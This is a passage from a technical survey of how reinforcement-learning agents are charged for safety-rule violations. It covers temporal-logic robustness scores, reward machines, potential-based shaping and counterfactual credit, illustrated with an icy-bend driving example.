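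The method does help against noise. Mehdipour and colleagues planned a path for a simulated robot that had to visit one region and then another, each within a time window. They then disturbed its movements at random, in 100 simulations at various noise levels. The plan that maximized a smoothed minimum and maximum failed 58% of the time, and the plan that maximized the averages failed 41% of the time. Under the second plan, the robot stayed in each region for two or three steps instead of one, so a disturbance at one step was less likely to ruin the visit. But the original rule required only a visit, so the averages add a preference for long visits that a designer may not want.

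### Why every score has a flaw

Varnai and Dimarogonas asked which properties a score for "and" can have at once. Let A(x, y) be the combined score of two parts with scores x and y. Three properties seem desirable:

- A is sound, so it is negative exactly when at least one part is negative.
- A is *idempotent*, so two parts with the same score x have a combined score of x.
- A is smooth, so small changes in the parts have gradual effects, without jumps or kinks.

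They proved that no score can have all three. If y stays fixed at a positive value while x rises through zero, soundness makes A change sign. A smooth function can change sign only by passing through zero, so A(0, y) = 0 for every positive y. This holds however small y is, so the slope of A in the y direction is zero at (0, 0). The same argument with x and y exchanged shows that the slope in the x direction is zero too.

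If both parts rise from 0 to a tiny amount ε, the change in a smooth function A is approximately the sum of the two slopes times ε, which is 0. But idempotence requires A(ε, ε) to equal ε, which is a contradiction.

Each score above has a different flaw. The minimum is sound and idempotent but has a kink wherever two parts tie. Log-sum-exp is smooth, but two parts that each score x combine to x − (log 2)/β, so it is neither idempotent nor sound. The averages are sound and idempotent but discontinuous. On the icy bend, the score jumps from 0 to about 0.2 as the final margin rises just above zero.

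Varnai and Dimarogonas designed a compromise that is smooth except where parts tie for the minimum. For a broken rule, let m be the worst margin and dᵢ = (ρᵢ − m)/m, which is 0 for the worst part and negative for the others. The score is

A = m × [e^((1+ν)d₁) + … + e^((1+ν)dₙ)] / [e^(νd₁) + … + e^(νdₙ)],

where a larger ν brings it closer to the minimum. With ν = 3, the value in their tests, the icy bend scores −0.998. When the margin at step 4 rises from 3 to 5, the score actually gets worse, by about six millionths. The effect is negligible here, but it isn't a mistake in the formula. Varnai and Dimarogonas point out that any score with all the properties on their list must sometimes fall when a margin rises. Their definition of lifting the shadow covers only the case in which all the margins start out equal.

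They compared the three scores on a simulated robot that had to keep visiting two small regions, each at least once every four seconds. The learning algorithm tried variations on the robot's movements and shifted towards the better ones. In some tests a controller nudged the robot towards the right timing. The table gives the share of 25 runs that found a workable solution.

| Score | No guidance | Weak guidance | Strong guidance |
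|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 84% | 100% | 100% |
| Averages | 48% | 28% | 92% |
| Compromise | 60% | 100% | 100% |

The compromise satisfied the rule 20–25% faster than the minimum. But without guidance, the plain minimum succeeded in 21 runs and the compromise in 15, a gap that could be due to chance. The averages did worse than the minimum, probably because the algorithm handled their jumps poorly. So shadowing slowed learning somewhat on this task but didn't prevent it.

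### A good average can hide violations

Scores for single trajectories have to be combined across many, and maximizing their average can favour a dangerous route. Suppose one route round the bend clears the barrier by 10 metres half the time and ends 1 metre past the barrier's line the other half, for an average score of 4.5. A second route always clears it by 1 metre and scores 1. An agent that maximizes the average will take the first route and crash in half of its drives.

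*Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Specifications via Reinforcement Learning* (2015) defends the average score. It points out that when no policy can satisfy a rule, all policies tie on the probability of success, but the average score is still highest for the one that comes closest to satisfying it. It also offers a proof that, for certain "eventually" rules, the policy with the highest average score also has the highest chance of success. But the proof varies only the chance of success and holds fixed how good the successes are and how bad the failures are. The two routes differ in both respects, so the proof doesn't cover a choice between them.

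Log-sum-exp charges have an unplanned advantage here. With β = 1, the gamble has an expected charge of (e^(−10) + e)/2, or about 1.36, and the steady route has a charge of 0.37. The agent now prefers the steady route, because large violations raise the charge far more than large margins lower it. This holds whenever β is above about 0.33. For "eventually" rules, the exponential has the opposite effect. The reward at each step is e^(βρₜ), so rare, very large successes dominate the average and the gamble looks even better than before.

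These preferences also undermine Wang and colleagues' claim that maximizing the expected exponentials maximizes a lower bound on the expected score. The bounds on log-sum-exp hold for individual trajectories, but not for averages over random outcomes. As β grows, the objective for an "always" rule approaches the worst possible outcome, and the objective for an "eventually" rule approaches the best one.

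Beirami and Islam (2026), in *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control*, show that average robustness can hide violations. They tested controllers for a simulated F-16 fighter that had to stay within 2% of its target airspeed for the last five seconds of a flight, despite noise, delays and a sudden change of target. Two versions had the same average robustness, 0.017, but one kept the rule in 15 of 20 flights and the other in 19. Both used the same trained policy, whose reward contained no temporal logic, and differed only in the filter that corrected the throttle in flight. The result therefore shows a risk in evaluating controllers by their average robustness, but it doesn't test whether policies can learn from robustness.

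### Comparing whole plans

An agent that can predict the results of its actions doesn't need to divide the score. Kapoor, Balakrishnan and Deshmukh (2020), in *Model-based Reinforcement Learning from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, trained a neural network to predict how a system would move. At each step, their controller generated many sequences of actions, calculated the robustness of each predicted trajectory, and carried out the first action of the best sequence before planning again from the new state. With plans ten steps long, it consistently balanced a pole on a moving cart for the full 200 steps. On another task, a simulated robot arm reached its target every time.

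On the icy bend, if its plans reached at least step 6, such a controller would predict at step 2 that high speed followed by late braking ends in a collision. It would reject that plan but allow high speed followed by early braking. That is the right judgement, and it doesn't require a penalty on either action. But it depends on accurate predictions, and a violation beyond the end of the plan doesn't affect the choice.

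### Rewards from a tube

A newer approach decides in advance where the agent should be at every moment. Jagabathula, Sangeerth and Jagtap (2026), in *Tractable Reinforcement Learning for Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, use a *spatiotemporal tube*, a region that moves and changes size over time. A planning program builds the tube so that any trajectory that stays inside it satisfies the whole rule. For a round tube with centre c(t) and radius r(t), the reward at each step is

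k × (r(t) − distance from the agent to c(t)),

where k is a positive constant. The reward is positive inside the tube, highest at its centre and negative outside. The agent needs to know only its state and the time, since the planner has already dealt with the rule's logic.

Suppose a tube for the icy bend has a radius of 2 metres and is centred on clearances of 8, 7.5, 7, 6, 5 and 4 metres. With k = 1, the rewards for the crash are 2, 1.5, 1, −1, −2 and −3. The first penalty falls on the late braking at step 4, two steps before the collision, when the car still has 3 metres of clearance. This is much more useful than the robustness score, which gives no information about that step.

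The improvement comes from the plan, though, not from an analysis of causes. High speed at step 2 still earns a reward because this tube doesn't restrict speed. A tube that did would also penalize a car that drives fast but brakes in time. Staying in the tube is sufficient for safety but not necessary, so the agent can be penalized for harmless departures. For example, a car that finished with 10 metres of clearance would get −4 at step 6, which is worse than the reward for crashing.

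Adding up the rewards is also a problem because time spent near the centre of the tube can make up for a brief excursion outside it. Jagabathula and colleagues also use a box-shaped tube, where the reward is the sum of the margins in each dimension. An agent that is 3 units inside the tube in one dimension and 1 unit outside it in another still gets a positive reward if the dimensions have equal weight.

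Jagabathula and colleagues trained policies for three simulated systems: a wheeled robot, a cart with a pole to balance, and a spacecraft. Training took about an hour for the robot and 15 minutes for each of the others. The spacecraft stayed within its limit on control effort, which an earlier tube controller had exceeded. But the cart briefly left its tube between seconds 10 and 12, exactly when the rule required it to be in a target zone. They see the cart's smooth recovery as an advantage over controllers that fail completely at the boundary, but acknowledge that leaving the tube could cause a collision in other settings.

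The paper gives example trajectories but no violation rates, and it includes no agent trained on a robustness reward for comparison. The tests therefore show that agents can learn complicated timed tasks from tube rewards, but not that they do so better or more safely than with the alternatives.

### Which instants made the rule fail?

A monitor that runs alongside the agent can't calculate the final robustness until the episode is over. The classic solution is to report the best score still possible. *Online Causation Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the weakness of this approach with a car that must always stay below a speed of 10. The car passes the limit at time 20 and reaches 15 at time 30, so the best possible score falls to −5 and can't rise again. The car is back within the limit at time 35 and speeds again from time 40 to 45, but the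 monitor keeps reporting −5 throughout.

The first violation sets the score, so an agent that learned from this score would have no reason to slow down after time 30. It would also have no reason to avoid the second violation, as long as its speed stayed at or below 15.

Zhang and colleagues propose a monitor that reports which instants are responsible for the failure. It collects them in a *violation epoch*, a set of pairs that each consist of a basic condition and a time. The set grows according to the structure of the rule:

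- A basic condition that fails contributes itself and the time at which it failed.
- A broken "and" rule contributes the epochs of the parts that failed.
- A broken "always" rule contributes the epochs of all the moments at which its inner rule failed.
- A broken "eventually" rule contributes the epochs of every moment in its interval, since its inner rule failed at all of them.

For the speed limit, the epoch contains both periods of speeding and nothing in between.

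In their second example, the car must start to slow down within 5 units of time whenever its speed exceeds 10. It begins speeding at time 20 and doesn't slow down until time 30. The epoch contains "speed above 10" from 20 to 25 and "not slowing down" from 20 to 30. This accounts for a missed deadline better than the robustness score does, because the epoch includes every moment at which the agent could have complied and didn't. The maximum used in the score picks out only the moment when the agent came closest to complying.

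A numerical version computes the *causation distance*, or how far the present instant is from joining the epoch. In the deadline example, the distance is −3 at time 30 and +5 at time 35, so it shows the recovery. Using it loses no information, because the classic monitor's score always equals the lowest causation distance so far.

### An instant is not an action

On the icy bend, the causation distance is the current clearance, which is 8, 7, 6, 3, 1 and −1 at steps 1 to 6. Only step 6 is in the epoch, so the monitor blames the same step as terminal attribution. It doesn't blame the late braking because the clearance was still positive then.

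The word "causation" can mislead here, because a violation epoch explains why a formula is false given the recorded values, but not why those values occurred. If the car's brakes had failed at time 20, the epoch in the deadline example would be the same, even though the driver could have done nothing about it. The monitor doesn't evaluate other actions the agent might have taken.

Nobody seems to have trained an agent with causation distances as its reward. Doing so would probably correct one fault of the classic score, because a penalty for each negative distance would give a speeding car a reason to slow down and not speed again.

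The closest work, *Moral reinforcement learning using actual causation* (2022), starts from a different idea of causation. Its reward depends on whether the agent was responsible for a bad outcome, such as a fire in an example about camping. Deciding this requires a causal model of how the events depend on one another, which an STL formula doesn't provide. The judgement also affects the reward only at the end of the episode, so the agent still has to learn which of its steps made it responsible.

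## What does a monitor that charges each move towards a violation teach?

A program that detects when an agent breaks a rule can often detect when the agent is partway to breaking it. For example, an agent that has opened a confidential file only has to email it to an outside address to cause a leak. A *monitor* reads the trajectory step by step and tracks this progress. The designer can then penalize the agent for opening the file and reverse the penalty if the danger passes.

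### Turning a rule into an automaton

The simplest monitor is a *finite automaton*. It has a fixed set of states, and each event moves it to another state or leaves it where it is. The rule about leaks needs three states: "clean", "file read" and "leaked". Opening the file moves the automaton from "clean" to "file read", and an outside email then moves it to "leaked". An outside email in the "clean" state changes nothing.

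*Formal Language Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Quint, Xu and colleagues, 2019) builds a safety cost from such an automaton. A translation function turns each step into a symbol, such as "left" or "right". The automaton reads the symbol and changes state, and a cost function assigns the new state a cost, usually 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. One of the paper's rules forbids dithering, which means moving left, right, left and right in a row, or the reverse. The automaton only has to record how much of a forbidden pattern the agent has just completed.

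The agent also needs to observe the monitor's state, or its cost critic will again average over leaks and harmless emails. Quint and colleagues therefore add the automaton's state q to the environment's state s, so the agent acts on the pair (s, q).

### Reward machines

A *reward machine* is an automaton that also produces rewards. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot that must bring coffee to an office without stepping on any decorations. The machine starts in the state "no coffee" and moves to "has coffee" when the robot reaches a coffee station. Reaching the office in that state ends the episode with a reward of 1, and stepping on a decoration ends it with no reward. The reward for entering the office depends on the robot's history, but the machine's state contains everything relevant about that history, so any standard learning algorithm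 can handle the problem when given both the environment's state and the machine's. For a safety rule, the designer attaches penalties to the transitions instead of rewards.

Because the designer wrote the machine, the agent can also learn from what would have happened in other machine states. Suppose the agent sends a harmless outside email while the monitor is in "clean". The transition table shows that the same email would have been a leak in "file read", so the agent can learn the charge for a leak before any leak occurs. After every step, Toro Icarte and colleagues give the learning algorithm one experience for each machine state, with the charge that would have applied. They prove that a simple tabular algorithm still converges to an optimal policy.

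Rewarding progress through the machine can distort behaviour. Toro Icarte and colleagues describe another method, which trains a separate policy for each transition and rewards it for completing that transition. The policy for fetching coffee learns to go to the nearest coffee station, even if using a different one would shorten the whole trip.

### Charges that cancel out

In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described a kind of payment for progress that avoids this distortion. *Potential-based shaping* gives each state a number Φ, its *potential*. For a safety cost, the potential should be higher in states closer to a violation. When the monitor moves from state q to state q′, the agent pays its ordinary charge plus

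γΦ(q′) − Φ(q).

Moving towards danger therefore costs something, and moving back earns a refund. To find the effect on a whole trajectory, let qₜ be the monitor's state after step t, weight each step by γᵗ as before, and add up the extra charges:

γ[γΦ(q₁) − Φ(q₀)] + γ²[γΦ(q₂) − Φ(q₁)] + … + γᵀ[γΦ(q_T) − Φ(q_(T−1))] = γᵀ⁺¹Φ(q_T) − γΦ(q₀)

The intermediate potentials cancel, as the predictions did in return decomposition. If the potential is zero at the start and end, the extra charges sum to zero on every trajectory, so they don't change any policy's expected total cost.

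Return decomposition is the special case where γ = 1 and the potential is the model's prediction. Its guarantee fails with discounting, but this proof holds for any discount because Φ(q′) is multiplied by γ.

In the icy bend example, suppose the monitor has a state called "fast on ice" with a potential of 0.5, and every other state has a potential of 0. The table shows the charges for the crash and for a drive in which the car brakes early, at step 4.

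| Step | Crash, γ = 1 | Early braking, γ = 1 | Crash, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | −0.05 |
| 4 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.05 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | −0.05 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Total | 1 | 0 | 0.53 after discounting |

Without discounting, the monitor charges 0.5 as soon as the car picks high speed and the remaining 0.5 when it collides, for a total cost of 1. In the other drive, slowing down in time cancels the initial 0.5. With γ = 0.9, the monitor also subtracts a small amount for each step the car stays in danger. This only offsets the discount on later charges, though it looks like a reward for staying in danger. The discounted cost of the crash stays at 0.53, whereas return decomposition raised it to 0.73.

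Shaping can make learning much faster. When only the crash was penalized, the simple one-step critic described earlier needed five collisions before its estimate for high speed changed. With shaping, the estimate changes the first time the car speeds, even if the car never crashes.

The potential at the end is easy to get wrong. If time runs out while the car is still going fast on ice, the monitor must cancel the earlier 0.5 penalty, or the car will be penalized for a violation that never happened. A designer might also give the collision a potential of 1, since nothing is closer to a violation, but this would make the total penalty for the crash 2 instead of 1.

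Refunds also conflict with methods, such as that of Jiang and colleagues, that penalize the agent as soon as its running total passes a limit. With a limit of 0.4, the car would be penalized at step 2, even if it later braked and finished with a total of 0. Such methods should track the original cost and use the shaped charges only for learning.

### What happens without refunds

A designer may want the monitor to penalize each move towards a violation without reducing the penalty when the agent moves back to safety. On the icy bend, a car that speeds up on ice and slows down again three times then gets a total penalty of 1.5, although it breaks no rule. A car that speeds up once and crashes also gets 1.5, with 0.5 for the speed and 1 for the collision. An agent that learns from these penalties has no reason to prefer the drive without a crash.

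He, Zhao and Liu (2023), in *AutoCost*, tested a cost of this kind on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal without entering hazards. They began with the usual cost, which is positive only when the robot is in a hazard. Neither CPO nor PPO-Lagrangian eliminated violations, even with a limit of zero. They then replaced this cost with

cₜ = max(dₜ₋₁ − dₜ, 0),

where dₜ is the distance to the nearest hazard. Any step that brings the robot closer to a hazard costs something, and moving away earns nothing.

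CPO quickly reached zero violations with this cost, but its reward was lower. A limit of zero forbids the robot from ever moving closer to the nearest hazard, even when the safe route to the goal requires it. PPO-Lagrangian came close to zero violations and still earned a satisfactory reward, so the same cost can produce quite different behaviour in different learning algorithms.

He and colleagues also tried a version with refunds, cₜ = dₜ₋₁ − dₜ, and neither algorithm reached zero violations. They concluded that a cost function must never be negative, but the experiment doesn't support such a general claim, because the cost as they define it doesn't penalize entering a hazard. Without discounting, the costs add up to d₀ − d_T, the starting distance minus the final distance. A robot that drives straight through a hazard and finishes farther from it than it started therefore has a negative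 total cost. Potential-based shaping would have added the refunds to the original cost, which would still have penalized the violation.

AutoCost automates the search for a better cost. It starts with 50 small neural networks that each turn the robot's readings of nearby hazards into an extra cost that is never negative. For each network, He and colleagues trained one agent with CPO and another with PPO-Lagrangian, and measured how often the agents entered a hazard. They kept the best tenth of the networks, altered them at random to produce the next generation, and repeated the process. Once more than a tenth of the networks led to zero violations, they chose among those by reward.

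The winning network assigned a cost when the robot was close to a hazard, in effect making the hazard larger. With this cost added to the original one, both algorithms reached zero violations in the environment used for the search and in three others with different tasks or obstacles. They also did so with a wheeled robot. With a four-legged robot, only PPO-Lagrangian reached zero, because CPO never learned the task. Enlarging the hazards by hand also eliminated violations, but the robot earned much less reward.

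Here too, the added cost made both algorithms safer but lowered their reward. Neither algorithm brought the combined cost down to its limit of zero, but trying to do so drove the original cost to zero. AutoCost therefore achieves safety by setting a stricter target than the designer's, whereas potential-based shaping aims to keep the target unchanged.

### Potentials based on the time to a violation

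Quint and colleagues estimate the potential from the agent's own behaviour. For each monitor state, they measure how many steps usually pass before the next violation, and set

Φ(q) = (1/2)^(expected steps to a violation from q / baseline).

The baseline is the episode length divided by the budget, so an episode of 1,000 steps with a budget of 25 has a baseline of 40 steps. A state that usually leads to a violation in 40 steps has a potential of 0.5, and one that usually leads to a violation in 10 has a potential of 0.84. The estimates change as the agent improves, so the monitor charges a car less for driving fast on ice once it has learned to brake early. Quint and colleagues update the estimates only between episodes, so that charges and refunds within an episode match.

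The potentials at the start and end of an episode are generally not zero, so this shaping can change the total cost. Since every potential lies between 0 and 1, the change can't exceed β, the factor that multiplies the shaping charges. The change is small relative to a budget of 25 unless β is large.

Their clearest result comes from adding the monitor's state to the agent's state. They used PPO-Lagrangian to train two simulated robots on six navigation tasks each, with and without this addition. The addition reduced the cost accumulated during training on 11 of the 12 tasks. On one box-pushing task, the cost fell from 54% to 6% of what an unconstrained agent incurred. By the end of training, violations were lower on nine tasks and reward was higher on seven. The robot's sensors already measured the distance to the nearest hazard, and the monitor divided that distance into ten levels, so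 the benefit probably came from a simpler summary of the danger rather than from memory.

The shaping charges helped less. On the navigation tasks, they improved reward for a given level of cost only when the penalty on cost was small, which left both reward and cost high. Quint and colleagues also tested eight combinations of a rule and an Atari game, trying various penalties with and without shaping. The setting with the fewest violations used shaping in only three of them, and in one of those even an unconstrained agent never broke the rule.

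The same monitor can also block violations. Before the agent acts, a program checks whether the chosen action would move the automaton into a violating state and, if so, substitutes the agent's next choice. This prevented every violation in the Atari tests. Results were mixed when Quint and colleagues used blocking during training and then switched it off. In six combinations, the agents broke the rule at most about once in 900 steps. In Space Invaders, however, one rule forbade moving the same way four times in a row, and the agents broke it 14.6 times per 100 steps, compared with 10.9 for an agent trained without any constraint. Blocking may keep an agent from learning to avoid violations, because the agent never experiences one.

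### Ranking safety above other aims

Most tasks have several requirements, and a car that avoids every collision by standing still is not much use. Berducci, Aguilar and colleagues (2025), in *HPRS*, combine safety, the main goal and comfort in one potential. For a car that must complete a lap, it is

Ψ = s + s·p + s·p·(k₁ + … + k₅).

Here s is 1 until the car hits a wall and 0 afterwards, p is the fraction of the lap it has completed, and each k is a score between 0 and 1 for a comfort rule, such as steering smoothly. At each step, the car's reward is the change in Ψ, and it gets an extra reward of 1 for finishing the lap. Comfort adds little to Ψ until the car has made progress, and neither progress nor comfort adds anything after a collision.

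The safety score stays at 1 however close the car gets to a wall, so it gives no early warning. Only the comfort rule for staying near the centre of the track penalizes the car for drifting towards a wall. For safety itself, the method is mostly terminal attribution with a penalty that depends on what the car has achieved so far. Halfway round the track with perfect comfort, Ψ is 1 + 0.5 + 2.5 = 4, and a collision reduces it to 0.

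Berducci and colleagues prove that adding these rewards doesn't change the best policy, but their proof omits the condition that the potential must be zero at the end. The potential starts at 1, so without this condition a car that runs out of time halfway round keeps a gain of 3, while a car that crashes has a net loss of 1. With the condition, both cars would lose 1. The original reward doesn't distinguish between them either, since it is given only for finishing. Enforcing the condition would therefore remove the preference for an unfinished lap over a crash.

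Training also departs from the theorem's assumption of no discounting, because Berducci and colleagues trained with γ = 0.99 and left γ out of the shaping formula. The car therefore earns a small extra reward at every step it spends in a state with high potential, which encourages comfort throughout the lap. The designers want comfort, but shaping that met the theorem's assumptions would not add this preference.

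*Hierarchical Potential-based Reward Shaping from Task Specifications* (Berducci, Aguilar and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the work, reports how the trained agents behaved. The table gives the percentage of test episodes that were safe, then the percentage that were both safe and successful.

| Task | Ranked potential | Reward designed by hand | Robustness of the whole episode | Weighted sum, safety weighted most |
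|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving a lap | 97 / 73 | 74 / 74 | 38 / 32 | 96 / 75 |
| Following a car | 100 / 99 | 97 / 97 | 94 / 12 | 82 / 81 |
| Landing a spacecraft | 91 / 91 | 98 / 72 | 92 / 0 | 94 / 91 |
| Walking on flat ground | 96 / 96 | 99 / 99 | 96 / 45 | 43 / 43 |
| Walking on rough ground | 85 / 85 | 84 / 29 | 98 / 0 | 6 / 3 |

The ranked potential was the most consistent method, coming within about three percentage points of the best result for safe success on every task. It was not always the safest. On rough ground, the agents trained on robustness were safe in 98% of episodes but never reached the goal. The landing agents, by contrast, broke a safety rule in 9% of episodes, which accounted for nearly all their failures.

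The comfort rules also changed what the car learned. With them, it stayed below the maximum speed 99% of the time, up from 36%, but above the minimum speed only 48% of the time, down from 89%.

### Monitors with clocks

An ordinary automaton records the order of events but not the time between them, so it handles deadlines poorly. *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (August 2026) translates rules in signal temporal logic into *timed automata*, which also have a clock. In one example, a robot must reach the region between positions 3 and 5, and return within 1 unit of time whenever it leaves.

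Such a rule can create several deadlines at once. When the robot leaves the region, the automaton splits into two copies, and both must succeed. One checks for further departures, and the other starts a clock for the robot's return. If a rule offers alternatives, the agent chooses which one to pursue. A *memory list* stores the running clocks and the weight of each part of the rule, and the agent sees this list as part of its state.

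The weights always add up to 1, and each split divides a weight equally. The reward at each step is a small constant, here 0.1, times the weight on the parts of the rule that are in good order. Near the edge of the region, the monitor allows for measurement error by treating the robot as partly inside and partly outside. The table follows the paper's example.

| Position | Time since last observation | Still watching | Deadline running | Deadline met | Deadline missed | Reward |
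|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 3.1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.08 |
| 5.0 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.07 |
| 3.8 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.09 |

At position 3.1, the robot is barely inside the region, so the monitor treats it as 60% inside and 40% outside. Half of that 40% starts a clock, and the reward falls to 0.08. At position 5.0, exactly on the edge, part of this deadline counts as met, and a new clock starts. By the last observation, the older clock has reached 1.2, so a weight of 0.1 moves permanently to "missed", and no later reward can exceed 0.09.

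This divides the blame for a missed deadline sensibly. The reward falls as soon as the robot leaves the region, recovers if it returns in time, and falls permanently if it misses the deadline. A robustness score for the same deadline would reflect the robot's state at a single moment.

The paper proves that a policy with the highest possible return, 1, satisfies the rule with certainty. A lower return gives less assurance. With sharp boundaries, each new deadline takes half of the remaining weight, so the first deadline carries a weight of one half, the second a quarter and the tenth about a thousandth. Missing the tenth deadline breaks the rule just as missing the first does, but it barely lowers the agent's return.

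The experiments used five simulated systems: a cart that balances a pole, two robot arms that reach for or push objects, a more complex robot arm and a robotic hand. In each, the specifications concerned a single position, x. The simpler specification required the agent to move x above 3 and then below −3, while always keeping it between −6 and 6. The full specification also required the agent to return x to between −2 and 2 within 30 steps of any visit to either target region. Episodes lasted up to 500 steps, and the agents' only reward was derived from the specification.

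The comparison agents received a robustness score as their reward at every step. Some also saw the last 5, 50 or 500 positions, and others had a recurrent network that could learn its own summary of the past. All the agents trained with the same algorithm, PPO, for 400,000 steps, with five runs per method.

On the simpler specification, the agents with the reward machine soon satisfied the rule in every test episode. They did better than the other agents on every system except the more complex arm, where the others were competitive. On the full specification, the agents with the reward machine satisfied the rule in all or nearly all episodes, but the robustness-trained agents did much worse than they had on the simpler one. The small weight on late deadlines evidently did little harm in these tests.

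A version without the allowance for measurement error satisfied the rule about as often, though usually by smaller margins. Satisfying the rule therefore didn't depend on measuring the agent's distance from a boundary.

The two groups of agents differed in both charges and memory, so the comparison can't show which made the difference. Agents that saw 500 positions had the whole episode available, but they had to work out from raw numbers which deadlines were still running. Training an agent with the memory list and the robustness reward would separate the two explanations. The theory discounts future reward less on steps that are not yet in good order, but the experiments use a discount factor of 0.99 throughout. The published curves show the best result within a moving window before averaging, which makes every method look better than it typically was.

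### Degrees, counts and limited memory

A monitor can also record how well the agent has followed a rule so far. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (Adalat and Belardinelli, 2025) adds *registers* to the automaton, which store numbers between 0 and 1. For the rule "always keep the pole balanced", a register stores the worst balance score so far, and the agent receives that number as a reward at every step. The shadowing problem therefore recurs, because after one bad wobble the agent earns no more for balancing the pole perfectly than for letting it wobble just as badly.

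Once the agent breaks a safety rule, it receives a fixed reward of zero or less for the rest of the episode, whatever else it achieves. A self-driving car that runs a red light can't make up for it by arriving early, but it also no longer has any reason to avoid running another.

The reward depends on the registers, but the combined state that Adalat and Belardinelli define for the agent doesn't include them. Two situations can therefore look the same to the agent but earn different rewards.

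Adalat and Belardinelli compared their graded monitors with yes-or-no monitors on 12 standard tasks and measured how much of each task the agent completed, averaged over training. The graded monitors did better on 11 tasks, although often only slightly. Rewards designed by hand did better than the graded monitors on nine. On a task designed to test safe exploration, agents completed 97% of the task with the hand-designed reward and 77% with the graded monitor. Adalat and Belardinelli don't report how often agents broke the safety rules, so these results concern the speed of learning more than safety.

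Finite automata also can't keep an unbounded count. An automaton can handle the battery example with ten states, one for each possible total from 0 to 24 units and one for the breach. But no finite automaton can check that an agent closes exactly as many files as it opens if the number of files has no limit.

*Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli, 2025) uses a language for monitors that can store and compare numbers. In the main test, an agent on a grid reached a letter A that displayed a number N. It then had to visit B and C once each and D exactly N times, and it failed if it visited any letter out of order. The agent with this monitor learned the task for every N tested, up to 10. Agents with a different kind of monitor, written only for N up to 3, failed at higher values. For N up to 3, though, these agents learned faster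 than the first when they used the extra experiences that Toro Icarte and colleagues proposed.

In a smaller test, Donnelly and colleagues isolated the value of showing the agent the monitor's state. They fixed N at 1 and trained two agents that received rewards only for the monitor's verdicts. The agent that could see the monitor's state learned to succeed every time, while the one that couldn't never learned the task reliably. Adding rewards for each step forward made little difference. In this small task at least, the memory that the monitor's state provides mattered more than the timing of the rewards, which makes memory a plausible explanation for the results with timed automata as well.

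Giving a monitor more memory also creates problems. A monitor that stores arbitrary numbers can have infinitely many states, and simple tabular algorithms are then no longer guaranteed to find the best policy. In the experiments, the memory list for timed automata had room for 50 entries. When the list is full, the monitor discards any new deadline and counts its weight as lost, so an agent can lose reward for a deadline it later meets.

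### Wrong potentials and missing rules

As with return decomposition, a correct total doesn't show that the charges are useful. If the designer gives "fast on ice" a potential of 5, the monitor charges the car 5 at step 2 and 1 − 5 = −4 at the collision. The total is still 1, and braking is still better than crashing because its charge is −5. But a critic that has learned little will rate the collision as much better than staying in danger. A potential should therefore not exceed the cost of the violation it warns about.

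The theorem also holds if the potential has the wrong sign. Toro Icarte and colleagues compute potentials by finding how much reward the agent could still get from each machine state if it could trigger any event. In the coffee example with γ = 0.9, this value is 0.9 before the robot has coffee and 1 afterwards. Using it as the potential gives the robot a penalty of 0.9 for stepping on a decoration before it has coffee. But they define the potential as the negative of this value, which in their formula gives the robot a reward of 0.9 for the same mistake. The best policy is the same either way, but the sign would change what the robot tries early in learning.

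A monitor can also have too few states. On the icy bend, the monitor charges nothing for braking late, because the car is in "fast on ice" both before and after. The designer could add a state for "fast and close to the bend" with a potential of 0.9. The charges would then be 0.5 for picking high speed, 0.4 for braking late and 0.1 for the collision, which is close to how each step changed the chance of a crash. But the designer has to know in advance that late braking is dangerous.

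Missing rules are more serious than poor potentials, because more training can't correct them. Suppose the agent copies the confidential file to a public folder instead of emailing it. The monitor for leaks has no rule for this, so it stays in "file read". If the potential there is 0.5, the agent gets its 0.5 back at the end of the episode, and its total penalty for the leak is zero. The same happens if the translation function fails to recognize an outside address.

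## Which actions would have changed the outcome?

A monitor can penalize only the dangers its designer foresaw. *Counterfactual credit* measures an action's blame more directly, by how the outcome would have differed if the agent had acted otherwise. It needs no list of dangerous situations, and it doesn't mistake an association for a cause, as cost redistribution can. For example, switching off the wipers wouldn't have prevented a collision in the snow, so using them gets no blame. But the method requires knowing what would have happened, and when a crash took several mistakes, there is no obvious way to divide the blame among them.

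### Replaying a drive with one action changed

A *structural causal model* separates the fixed rules of a process from its chance events. For an agent, the rules are

sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ, uₜ) and aₜ = π(sₜ, vₜ).

The functions f and π are deterministic, so all the randomness comes from u and v, which might stand for the grip of the road and the random draw that picks an action. The starting state and the values of u and v at every step determine the whole trajectory.

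Mesnard, Weber and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, give three steps for finding a counterfactual outcome:

1. Infer the chance events from the recorded trajectory.
2. Replace the action.
3. Run the rules forward again with the same chance events.

A cost critic averages over all the futures that could follow an action, including the random events that might occur in them, whereas a counterfactual concerns one drive and the random events that actually occurred in it.

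Suppose a car can pass a traffic island on either side, and each side is icy enough to cause a collision on half of all days. A critic gives both sides a cost of 0.5. One day the car goes left and crashes. Whether going right would have saved it depends on how the ice forms:

- If ice always covers both sides or neither, the car would have crashed anyway.
- If ice always covers exactly one side, the car would have been safe.
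- If each side freezes independently, the car would have had an even chance.

All three models predict the same crash rate for any policy, and no amount of driving can distinguish them if the car observes only the side it takes. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022), in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, warn that the choice among such models can significantly affect claims about causes. Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Machine Learning*, add that the available data often can't test causal assumptions, and sometimes no data could.

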